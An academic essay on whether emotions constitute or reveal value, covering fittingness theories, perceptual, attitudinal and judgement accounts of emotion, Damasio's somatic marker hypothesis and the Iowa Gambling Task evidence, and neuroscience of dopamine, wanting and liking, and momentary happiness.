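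Fittingness is easily confused with moral propriety. D'Arms describes someone who hears a cutting joke about a friend and thinks that a good friend would be angry. If the listener concludes that the joke isn't funny, he commits what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy, because a joke can be funny even when laughing at it would be disloyal. Similarly, someone who cleans a soldier's disfiguring wound should not feel disgusted, for the soldier's sake, but that doesn't make the wound less disgusting. D'Arms and Jacobson can accept that cruelty sometimes makes a joke less funny, but they argue that the harm done by laughing doesn't show that it has.

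### The demon who demands admiration

Many philosophers want to define fittingness in terms of reasons, so that someone is admirable if there is reason to admire him. To test this proposal, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen imagine an evil demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. You have an excellent reason to admire the demon, but he isn't admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. The problem also arises in ordinary cases. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, may have reason to care about knowledge for its own sake, because people who pursue nothing but pleasure tend to get less of it.

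Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard deny that there is a problem. They would say that the threat gives you a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to try to, but no reason to admire him. Gibbard's example is a courtier whose queen, Cleopatra, has ordered an unjust execution. It makes sense for the courtier to be angry with her, but also to want not to be, because his anger could get him killed. D'Arms and Jacobson object that a courtier who felt exactly as Gibbard recommends would be dangerously angry while vainly wishing that he weren't. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that useful effects give us reasons to act, so they should give us reasons for attitudes too.

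Parfit's supporters can reply that you can dig a ditch to avoid punishment but can't admire someone to avoid it, so perhaps the threat isn't a reason for admiration at all. This reply relies on the principle that something is a reason for an attitude only if a person could have the attitude for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, adapted from Mark Schroeder. Nate loves successful surprise parties, and his friends are waiting next door to give him one. There seems to be a reason for Nate to want to go next door, but he couldn't want to go for that reason, because learning about the party would ruin the surprise.

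Another solution accepts that the threat is a reason for admiration but counts only reasons that come from the object of an attitude. This works when the demon orders you to want a saucer of mud, because your reason comes from the benefits of wanting the mud and not from the mud itself. But it fails when the demon demands admiration for himself, since his readiness to punish you is one of his own properties. Excluding properties that depend on an object's relations to other things would rule out too much. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that people may value a dress for its own sake because Princess Diana owned it.

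In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way avoid the problem by treating fittingness as basic and using it to explain reasons, rather than defining it in terms of reasons. The demon's threat may be a reason to admire him, but it doesn't make admiration fitting, so he isn't admirable. Some philosophers object that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means. But people readily distinguish a joke that is funny from one that is wise to laugh at because the boss told it, so they seem to understand the notion well enough to use it, even if nobody can define it.

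### Circularity, egrets and friends

In 1939 W. D. Ross argued that defining "good" as "worthy of admiration" is circular. To admire something is partly to think that it is good, so the definition would amount to "worthy of being thought good". A. C. Ewing replied that people admire things for the qualities that make them good. Someone can admire a firefighter for going back into a burning house without first thinking that this was good.

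Ewing's reply is most convincing for particular emotions. D'Arms can describe shame without using the word "shameful", as a feeling of social inferiority with an urge to withdraw and to hide or get rid of whatever caused it. Goodness in general is harder to define this way, because the definition has to cover every favourable attitude, including desire, respect and admiration. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask why respect counts as favourable and reflecting on something does not. Answering that good things merit respect makes the definition circular again.

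Wiggins accepts the circle and argues that it is still informative. Ludwig Wittgenstein criticized Ewing's definition, comparing it to making a ball out of three lumps of mud instead of fitting together three pieces of stone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is worth learning that goodness, rightness and admiration fit together, however vague each of them is. That is fair, but a circular account can't explain goodness in terms of emotion, which is what Brentano and Ewing hoped to do.

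Krister Bykvist raised a different difficulty in 2009, about whether something can be valuable if nobody is able to respond to it. In his example, a world contains happy egrets but never any creature able to value anything. The egrets' pleasure seems good, yet nobody there could respond to it fittingly. Defenders reply that it is fitting for us to value it from here. This saves the analysis, although critics may suspect that valuing the pleasure is fitting only because the pleasure is good.

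Friendship is more of a problem for these accounts. Suppose you can rescue either a friend or a stranger from drowning, and the two outcomes would be equally good. It still seems fitting to prefer that your friend survives. So an attitude can fit one person's situation without showing that one outcome is better than another. The nurse's strong preference for her own patients may be entirely fitting and reveal a good deal about her values, even if other patients' recovery matters just as much.

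### Emotions as perceptions of value

Emotions might also reveal values that they don't create. Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring defend a perceptual theory, on which a person who fears a dog experiences it as dangerous, much as she sees it as brown. She doesn't have to infer the danger, and her fear can justify believing that the dog is dangerous unless she has reason to distrust that fear. The theory supports the evidential claim, mainly about goodness, but doesn't require the constitutive claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Tappolet among philosophers who think that neither value nor fittingness explains the other.

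Perceptual theorists often compare someone who fears flying while believing it is safe to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The passenger is still afraid even though she knows the accident statistics, just as a person who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal.

But nobody calls a person irrational for seeing the illusion, while the fearful passenger may well call herself irrational. Tappolet attributes this difference to the plasticity of emotions. People can change what they are disposed to fear, for example through practice or therapy, so it makes sense to expect the passenger to work on her fear. This explains why she should try to change, but whether it explains why her fear seems unreasonable now, before she has had time to change it, is less clear.

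Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni reject the comparison with perception. In *The Emotions* (2012), they argue that an emotion is an attitude towards something a person has already perceived, remembered, imagined or believed. When she believes that it is raining, she takes this to be true, but truth isn't part of what she believes about the weather. Similarly, when she fears a dog, she takes up a bodily attitude of readiness towards it, which is correct if the dog is dangerous. She learns about its teeth and growl by seeing and hearing them. On this attitudinal theory, the passenger's fear responds to what she imagines when the plane shakes, and is only as well founded as her picture of a crash. Because an emotion inherits its justification from whatever the person is responding to, the theory supports a weaker evidential claim about goodness.

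Michael Brady goes further in *Emotional Insight* (2013), arguing that emotions lead people to look for reasons to think something is good or bad, but are not themselves such reasons. Someone who sees that a traffic light is red doesn't look for further reasons to think that it is, but someone who wakes up frightened by a noise listens for another and wonders whether she locked the door. Fear holds her attention on the noise and moves her to find out whether she is in danger. If she then hears a window break, that justifies her belief that she is in danger, and her fear adds no further justification. For Brady, emotions help people understand what is good or bad by making them investigate.

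His argument is strongest when there is time to investigate. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong. If patients who made her uneasy have usually got worse, her unease is evidence that this one will too. Brady could answer that her track record supports the belief, and he would be right that without one she shouldn't rely on the feeling for long. But a feeling is still evidence for someone whose feelings have proved reliable on the matter at hand. This also suggests that the nurse should have asked what was wrong with the job that "felt wrong".

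### Valence as a representation or a command

Most of these philosophers discuss whole emotions, but Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, asks what makes emotions, moods and pains pleasant or unpleasant. He uses "valence" for a signal that need not be conscious, so his argument covers more than feeling.

Carruthers compares two theories of valence. Evaluativists, including Carruthers himself, hold that valence represents something as good or bad to some degree. An animal can have such a representation without a concept of goodness, just as it can register that one group is larger than another without a concept of number. Imperativists such as Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward hold that valence is a command about the experience it belongs to, either "more of me!" or "less of me!". If every decision also depends on valence, imperativism implies that people always choose in order to get experiences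 for themselves, so the nurse would have stayed for the sake of her own feelings and not for her patients.

Valence results from appraisals that respond to things that helped or harmed our ancestors, such as food and injury, and to whatever an individual has learned to associate with them. Carruthers argues that valence influences learning and choice because it carries information about these things, and that on the leading theories of representation it therefore represents adaptive value. An imperativist has to show that valence also contains a command. But the command seems unnecessary, because learning from prediction errors can be described entirely in terms of outcomes being better or worse than expected.

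He also argues that imperativists make a false prediction. If the unpleasantness of seeing a gruesome accident were a command to have less of the experience, people would automatically turn away, but they find it hard to look away. If the unpleasantness instead represents something bad, their attention makes sense, because bad things are important to know about.

Barlassina replies with the example of a general and a saint who both feel proud when a crowd applauds them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified by his. If pride represents its object as good, it is odd that the saint's pride feels bad. Carruthers answers that the saint appraises both his achievement, which seems good to him, and his pride in it, which seems a betrayal of his humility. This is plausible for the saint, but evaluativism will be hard to refute if its defenders can add another appraisal whenever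 a case looks awkward.

Even if Carruthers is right, adaptive value differs from both goodness and what a person cares about on reflection. A man who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad may find chicken revolting for weeks, even if he knows that a virus made him ill. But Carruthers notes that progress towards a person's goals produces positive valence and obstacles produce negative valence. So valence is some evidence of a person's values, but it also reflects much older concerns about food, safety and status.

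### The rationalist opposition

Immanuel Kant denied that morality could rest on feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who enjoys helping others until his own sorrows extinguish his sympathy. The man then helps someone purely from duty, and Kant says his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant argues that feelings depend on temperament and luck, while moral requirements bind every rational being. He tests an action by asking whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. He recognises a feeling of respect for the moral law but thinks reason produces it. So Kant rejects the constitutive claim about goodness, and he wouldn't treat sympathy as evidence of duty either.

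A follower of Hume will ask why the sorrowful man cares about duty, and will suspect that some feeling still moves him. Kant answers that reason alone can move people, which Hume's theory of motivation denies.

Christine Korsgaard's version, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), gives emotions a larger role. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. The nurse's pang of guilt is such an impulse, and it becomes a reason only if she endorses it. She decides whether to endorse it by considering who she takes herself to be, for example a nurse or a sister. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything in this way must also value humanity, in herself and in others, so the theory covers both what a person values and what is good.

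This account of a person's values handles the ashamed teenager well. He feels shame but doesn't endorse it, so it isn't one of his values. Sentimentalists can reply that when he steps back from the shame, he may be relying on another feeling, such as anger at how his family treats him. Korsgaard can accept this, because on her view the anger has no authority until he endorses it too. Sentimentalists will then ask what he endorses it with, if not another feeling.

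Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum oppose sentimentalism for a different reason. They argue that emotions are themselves judgements. Solomon held in *The Passions* (1976) that to be angry with someone is to judge that he has wronged you. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum describes her grief at her mother's death as a judgement that she had lost someone of great importance to her own life. This reverses the sentimentalist's explanation, on which the nurse values her patients because she is disposed to feel guilty about leaving them. For Solomon and Nussbaum, her guilt consists in judging that they matter and that she would be failing them. If they are right, emotions are very good evidence of a person's values, or at least of what she judges to be important, but much weaker evidence of what is good, since her judgements may be false.

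The fearful passenger is an awkward case for judgement theorists, because they have to say that she judges flying to be both safe and dangerous. People do contradict themselves, but they usually give up one of the beliefs once they notice, and she has long known that her fear conflicts with her belief that flying is safe. The perceptual theory better explains why her fear persists, though the judgement theory is better at explaining why it seems irrational.

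D'Arms raises a deeper objection against psychologists such as Lazarus, who explains guilt by an appraisal that one has transgressed a moral imperative. The objection also applies to judgement theories. If "transgression" just means an act that merits guilt, the appraisal can't explain what guilt is. Solomon and Nussbaum therefore need an account of wrongdoing that doesn't mention guilt. They could begin with the harm the nurse's departure would do and the promises it would break. D'Arms could accept all of this and still hold that calling her departure wrong adds only that she ought to feel guilty about it.

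## Whether good decisions depend on emotional signals in the body

The claim that emotions help to produce people's choices is easier to test than the claim that values consist in emotions, which experiments alone can't settle. The best-known scientific version of the first claim comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed in the 1990s that people make good decisions about their own lives partly because the body, or the brain's representation of it, reacts to an option and so marks it as good or bad. He arrived at this idea by studying patients who reasoned well but made disastrous decisions.

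### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

A brain tumour left one of these patients, known as E.V.R., with damage on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is active when people evaluate options. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe how he became unable to plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Yet his intellect seemed intact. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, report that he got perfect scores on a card-sorting test. When an experimenter described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he also solved them about as well as healthy people.

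Patients like E.V.R. also showed little emotion in situations that would move most people. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes an experiment that measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain reacted to pictures of mutilation and social catastrophe but hardly at all to landscapes. The vmPFC patients reacted to neither kind of picture. A sudden loud noise made them sweat as much as the others, so their sweat glands still worked.

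Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion helped cause the bad decisions. But the vmPFC contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and a tumour or stroke usually damages several at once, so the patients might have lost two separate abilities that happen to depend on neighbouring tissue.

### How a somatic marker would work

Damasio called the signals that these patients lacked somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. Suppose that the nurse once left a ward for an office job and had a miserable year. On his account, that year could influence her response to the medical device company in four steps:

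1. The bad outcome produces a bodily state, such as a tight stomach.
2. Her vmPFC stores a link between that state and the kind of option she chose. It doesn't store the state itself, only the means of bringing it back.
3. When a similar option comes up, the vmPFC reactivates the state. In the "body loop", her stomach tightens again and her brain senses the change. In the "as-if body loop", the brain areas that normally sense the body take on the same pattern of activity, but her body doesn't change.
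4. The reactivated state marks the option as bad. If she notices it, she feels alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her thinking.

Markers would let the nurse discard some options quickly and reason carefully about the rest. Damasio argues that without markers all options look nearly equal, so a person has to compare a huge number of possible outcomes by logic alone, which is slow and error-prone. But a marker can mislead, because it depends on what someone happened to experience. If the nurse refused the job because the interviewer sounded like a teacher who had humiliated her, a marker might have turned her against a good offer.

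### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa needed a laboratory test that these patients would fail. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player may switch decks at any time and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards.

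| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain on every card** | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| **Penalties in the first ten cards** | five, of $150 to $350 | one, of $1,250 | five, of $50 | one, of $250 |
| **Net result over ten cards** | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues gave the task to 44 healthy people, to E.V.R. and six similar patients, and to nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved towards C and D. The nine patients with other damage played just as well. E.V.R. and the patients like him kept going back to A and B. Like healthy players, they avoided a deck after it caused a large loss, but they returned to it sooner. E.V.R. did no better when he played again a month later, the day after that, and six months after that.

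The Iowa group then recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The vmPFC patients sweated when they lost money but not beforehand. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues interpret the missing early response as a failure to activate signals that distinguish choices with good futures from choices with bad ones.

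The group published its most famous result in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). The experimenters interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Healthy players reportedly began to choose well, and to sweat before risky choices, before they could say which decks were risky. Some of the vmPFC patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. The experimenters concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such biases may not be enough for good decisions.

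### What the players knew

The claim about unconscious guidance depends on how thoroughly the experimenters questioned the players. A player who suspects that deck B is bad may not say so when asked to "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game". Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students much more specific questions. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result and said which one they would choose if they had to stick with one for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. Someone who thinks that deck B pays $100 a card and costs $1,250 on one card in ten knows enough to work out that it loses $25 a card on average.

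At every interruption, including the one after 20 cards, most of the students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Almost everyone who chose well could also give estimates that justified the choice. The students' answers were better than their play. Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997 with another 20 students, who answered the original open-ended questions. This suggests that those questions were too vague to detect what players knew.

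These results removed the need to suppose that something unconscious guided the players. They don't show that the students used their knowledge when they chose. As Maia and McClelland acknowledge, a person can know why a choice is good and still make it for another reason.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the hypothesis had never depended on players not knowing which decks were bad. They said it concerns whether an emotional signal assists thinking, and that both may be conscious. They also asked why, if knowing which decks are bad makes people sweat, the patients who knew didn't sweat.

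Maia and McClelland (2005) answered the point about timing with a new analysis of their data. By the fiftieth card, at least 80% of their students knew that C and D were the good decks. The Iowa group had no statistically significant evidence that players began sweating more before choosing from the bad decks any earlier than that. The patients' damage might have cut the connections that normally link knowledge to both sweating and action. The missing sweat would then be another effect of the injury, not the cause of the bad choices.

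The meaning of the sweating is also unclear. In the original game, the bad decks are also the most variable, since their gains and losses are larger. Tomb and colleagues changed the game in 2002 so that the good decks varied more, and players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they preferred. Damasio's group suggested that the sweat reflected a bad feeling in the original game and a good one in the new version. That is possible, but if sweat can accompany either feeling, the player needs some other signal to decide whether to take the card.

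### Why the patients play badly

In the Iowa gambling task, every penalty arrives with the card that causes it. Someone who cares only about the next card should therefore still prefer decks C and D, which gain $25 a card on average, to A and B, which lose $25. This counts against the Iowa group's view that vmPFC patients choose A and B because they are blind to future consequences.

The order of the cards suggests a better explanation. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) lists the original decks card by card. After eight cards from each deck, a player would be $800 ahead on B, $400 ahead on D, $250 ahead on C and $150 ahead on A. The ninth card in deck B then costs $1,250. To play well, people have to abandon a deck that has been by far the best. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and vmPFC patients find it difficult even in very simple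 games.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The vmPFC patients then played about as well as healthy people. If they had needed somatic markers to tell good decks from bad, they should have failed this version too.

Bechara and colleagues argue that reversal learning itself requires an emotional "stop" signal, which would be a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland point to a more direct route, from the vmPFC straight to the striatum, a deeper region that helps to select actions. A signal on this route wouldn't have to pass through the body, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive it also impairs reversal learning. The recent paper *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also questions the bodily route, and quotes Damasio's description of a squirrel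 that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran".

Healthy players are less far-sighted than the Iowa group supposed. In the original game, the penalties in deck C mostly just cancel the gain, so players rarely experience a loss there. Chiu and Lin enlarged the gains and penalties so that C produced visible losses as often as A, while leaving the net result over ten cards unchanged. Their 48 students then chose C about as rarely as A. They preferred B and D, which pay out on nine cards in ten, and still did when they played another 100 cards. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites an earlier review in which participants chose B as often as D in 13 of 17 studies. If many healthy people like a deck that loses money overall, choosing it is weak evidence that a patient lacks a normal emotional signal.

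### Later evidence from skin conductance

Dunn and colleagues concluded in their review that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable. They found reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in decisions, but little evidence that feedback from the body causes people to play well.

In *Sweating the small stuff* (2019), Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues later reviewed 20 studies of healthy players. Across 15 of them, players with stronger anticipatory skin responses tended to choose better (*r* = .22), but the responses account for only about 5% of the variation in performance (*r*²). The correlation also fits Maia and McClelland's explanation, since players who understand the decks might both choose better and sweat more before a bad choice.

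Only eight studies compared the skin responses before good and bad decks, although this difference is central to the hypothesis. Simonovic and colleagues found that, on average across these studies, players sweated more before choosing from bad decks, but the effect was very small (*r* = .10). One study of 445 people accounted for two-thirds of the weight in that average, while the largest effects came from two studies with 12 people each. The pattern of results also suggests publication bias, meaning researchers may not have published studies that found no effect. In one of the eight studies, by Fernie and Tunney, players learned to choose well after about 40 cards without developing any anticipatory skin response.

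*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a simpler game with a clear reversal. Players chose between two machines that won or lost them 10 points. One always had a 50% chance of winning, while the other had a 70% chance for the first 40 rounds and a 30% chance afterwards. A second experiment lasted 200 rounds and had two reversals. Players found the better machine and adjusted when the odds changed, though imperfectly. Their anticipatory skin conductance didn't reliably predict good choices in either experiment. With only 36 people in each, the experiments could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the meta-analysis, but they count against the idea that a strong bodily signal drives this kind of learning.

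Skin conductance may also be too slow to separate the stages of a decision. Latibeaudiere and colleagues recommend recording electrical activity from the scalp, which can distinguish a player's evaluation of a deck from the choice and from the reaction to the result. So far those recordings are inconsistent too, since one signal that follows the result is larger after losses in some studies of healthy players and larger after wins in others. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, another recent review, still presents the 1997 experiment as some of the strongest support for Damasio.

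### What remains of the hypothesis

The evidence does not support the view that good decisions require a signal from the body. Damasio never fully held that view. He also proposed an as-if loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily state without changing the body, and he suspected that people use it more often than the body loop. But the as-if loop makes his hypothesis hard to test, because if someone chooses well without sweating, a defender can always say that the brain simulated the bodily state. A stored signal that an option has turned out badly, with no change in the body and perhaps no feeling, is also hard to distinguish from the value function of reinforcement learning. To show that they differ, researchers would need evidence that people choose worse when something disrupts the brain's representation of the body but leaves their ability to learn from rewards intact.

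No one has shown that emotion is necessary for good decisions in general, either. Bechara and colleagues themselves report that vmPFC patients make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks where normal emotional reactions interfere. E.V.R.'s ruined affairs are still strong evidence that people need the vmPFC to manage their lives. But patients who are worse at reversal learning also tend to have more trouble in everyday life, so a failure to adjust when outcomes change may explain much of what Damasio attributed to missing emotion.

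The more modest claim that emotion contributes to choice has better support. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol separate the research on patients, which they think suggests a key role for emotion in practical decisions, from Damasio's proposal about the mechanism. Someone can therefore reject somatic markers and still accept that emotion matters. Some experimental evidence from healthy people also supports the modest claim. In a study that Simonovic and colleagues describe, Hinson and colleagues had players of the gambling task hold emotional words in mind. Positive words improved their choices and negative words made them worse. The words carried no information about the decks, so affect can change what people choose even when it is unrelated to the options.

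## Reward, wanting, liking and feeling in the brain

Damasio held that something like a feeling helps people choose. Neuroscientists who study reward explain many of the same choices with a value signal, which is brain activity that reflects how good an option is and changes with experience. If this signal is itself a feeling, the two explanations are nearly the same. If it isn't, someone could keep choosing something without enjoying it.

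### Dopamine and prediction error

The best-known candidate for such a signal comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a task in which a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light.

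The prediction error in temporal-difference learning changes in the same way, but pleasure probably doesn't. Once the monkeys had learned to expect the juice, the neurons stopped responding to it. The monkeys presumably still enjoyed it, although nobody measured this.

Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. Once a rat knows that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food no longer surprises it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame this effect by artificially activating rats' dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about the added cue as if the reward had surprised them.

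Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they also list exceptions. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in the monkey experiments behaved this way, and dopamine neurons that project to different regions do different things. In mice, for example, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identifies dopamine activity that tracks how unexpected a movement is, whether or not the movement is rewarded. This activity strengthens the tendency to repeat an action. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The simplest model rules this out, but a small change to the model can account for it. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* presents evidence that animals also need dopamine to learn about events that involve no reward.

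A more basic challenge to the standard model is how fast animals learn. The model's learning rate is fixed, so more pairings of a cue with a reward in an hour should produce more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing is proportional to the time between rewards. By this rule, mice that get ten times as many pairings in an hour learn no more in that hour. The researchers explain this with a model called ANCCR, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for what came before it. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, dopamine in this model marks an event as a likely cause of reward rather than carrying a prediction error.

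Qian and colleagues tried to decide between the models by giving animals extra rewards that the trained cue didn't predict. The animals' response to that cue weakened more when the extra rewards came unannounced than when another cue announced them, which favours the prediction-error model. But *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat the two cues as alike. Then, if every reward follows one cue or the other, a general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the trained cue's own link to reward.

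Prediction error still describes many dopamine signals well, at least in simple tasks, but researchers dispute whether it is the cause of learning. Neither model has a term for feeling.

### A common currency for choice

A prediction error signals that an outcome was better than expected, but choosing also requires comparing options that may have little in common. The nurse, for example, had to weigh a larger salary against her patients. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain compares options by placing them all on a single scale of value, much as a market prices both bread and haircuts.

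Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher are prominent defenders of this hypothesis. In 2011 they scanned people choosing among gambles for money and gambles for food. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the value a person placed on either kind of prize, while other regions responded to only one kind. In *The root of all value* (2012), they combined 13 brain-imaging studies and again found a part of the vmPFC that tracked the value of several different goods.

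Brain scans can't fully establish a common scale. The smallest volume a scanner can measure holds many neurons, so the same spot could contain some that respond to food and others that respond to money. People also usually pay more attention to the option they value more, get more excited about it and prepare to pick it, so activity that rises with value may reflect any of these instead.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv develop this second point in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They argue that the brain doesn't by default represent value on a common scale, because it can choose without doing so. An animal could learn a policy, meaning a tendency to take each action in each situation. If pressing the left lever brings food, the tendency to press left gets stronger, and the animal never has to store how much pressing left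 is worth. People also use rules of thumb. The nurse might refuse every job that would take her away from patients and look at the salary only if a job passes that test.

Preferences are also less stable than they would be if people valued everything on a single scale. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but set a higher selling price on the unlikely one. If the choice and the price were based on the same stored value, they should agree.

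Defenders of a common currency can say that the brain computes values afresh each time, and that the result depends on what the question brings to mind. They can also point out that a person who has never had to choose between a concert and a day's fishing can do so at once, without relying on habit. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2007 that people with vmPFC damage were unusually inconsistent even when they chose between foods or colours, so the region helps keep preferences consistent. But it might do so by helping people compare options one feature at a time. Hayden and Niv's argument leaves a common currency possible, and perhaps likely when someone has to name a price, but removes the assumption that every choice requires one. A researcher who fits a value function to a person's choices may therefore summarize them accurately without having found anything in that person's brain.

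### Wanting and liking

Even if the brain does assign values to options, "reward" still covers two processes that can occur without each other, according to the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Liking is the pleasure reaction when a reward arrives. Wanting, which he also calls incentive salience, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on an animal. Berridge often puts both words in quotation marks, because neither process has to be conscious and wanting in his sense is not a considered desire.

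Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ever when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with a mutation that gives them extra dopamine ran faster than normal mice towards a sweet reward but showed no more signs of liking it. Opioids, by contrast, increased lip-licking when researchers injected them into small spots in the nucleus accumbens, which dopamine neurons also reach.

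Wanting also depends on the state of the body. Food tastes better to a hungry person, and Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing that learned cues for food likewise become more or less attractive depending on hunger. Salt is an unusually good test of this because laboratory rats get so much sodium in their diet that they have almost never lacked it.

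Mike Robinson and Berridge ran such a test in 2013. Whenever a certain lever slid into the cage, they squirted water about as salty as the Dead Sea into a rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to back away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state these animals had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats hurried over to sniff and nibble it. They had never tasted the salt while short of sodium, and they got none during this test. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise notes that rats seek salt when they first lack it, before they can relearn its value.

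Simple temporal-difference learning can't explain this. It gives the lever a negative value that changes only after further experience, so the rats should have kept away until they had tasted the salt again. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the body's present state adjusts the learned value when the animal meets the cue. With invented numbers, if the lever's learned value is −1 and a shortage of sodium adds 2, the lever is now worth +1. The rats might instead have remembered that the lever brings salt and worked out that they should go to it, but they would also have had to know that salt would now be good for them, which nothing in their experience had taught them.

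Dopamine neurons' response to salt also reverses when the body needs sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salty water, these neurons fired below their usual rate. In sodium-depleted rats, the same taste produced bursts of firing larger than those for sugar.

These results show that the rats could want something they had not learned to like. But a lack of sodium also makes salt taste good, so the results don't show rats wanting something they would dislike. The evidence for wanting without liking comes from the experiments that altered dopamine directly.

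Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to the drug and its cues, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how amphetamine or a history of drug exposure increases the pull of a cue for sugar in rats. Some evidence from people also supports this. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that mimic dopamine, and many stop when their doctors lower the dose.

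Other researchers put more weight on habit or on relief from withdrawal, and some users go on enjoying a drug for years. But the theory doesn't have to explain every addiction to show that choices can track wanting without liking. A man might smoke every hour, get little pleasure from it and wish he could stop. An observer who had only a record of his choices would conclude that cigarettes are among the best things in his life.

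### A model of momentary happiness

A rat's lip-licking shows that it reacts to sugar as if it were pleasant, but can't show what the rat feels. People can say how they feel, and the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues used such reports to build *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). Their volunteers repeatedly chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and every few rounds they rated how happy they were at that moment. The model predicts the rating after round *t*:

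$$\text{happiness}(t) = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here *CR* is the sure amount, if the player took it in round *j*. If the player gambled instead, *EV* is the gamble's average payoff, and *RPE* is the reward prediction error, the actual payoff minus the average. The weights *w* measure how much each of these matters to a given person, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less.

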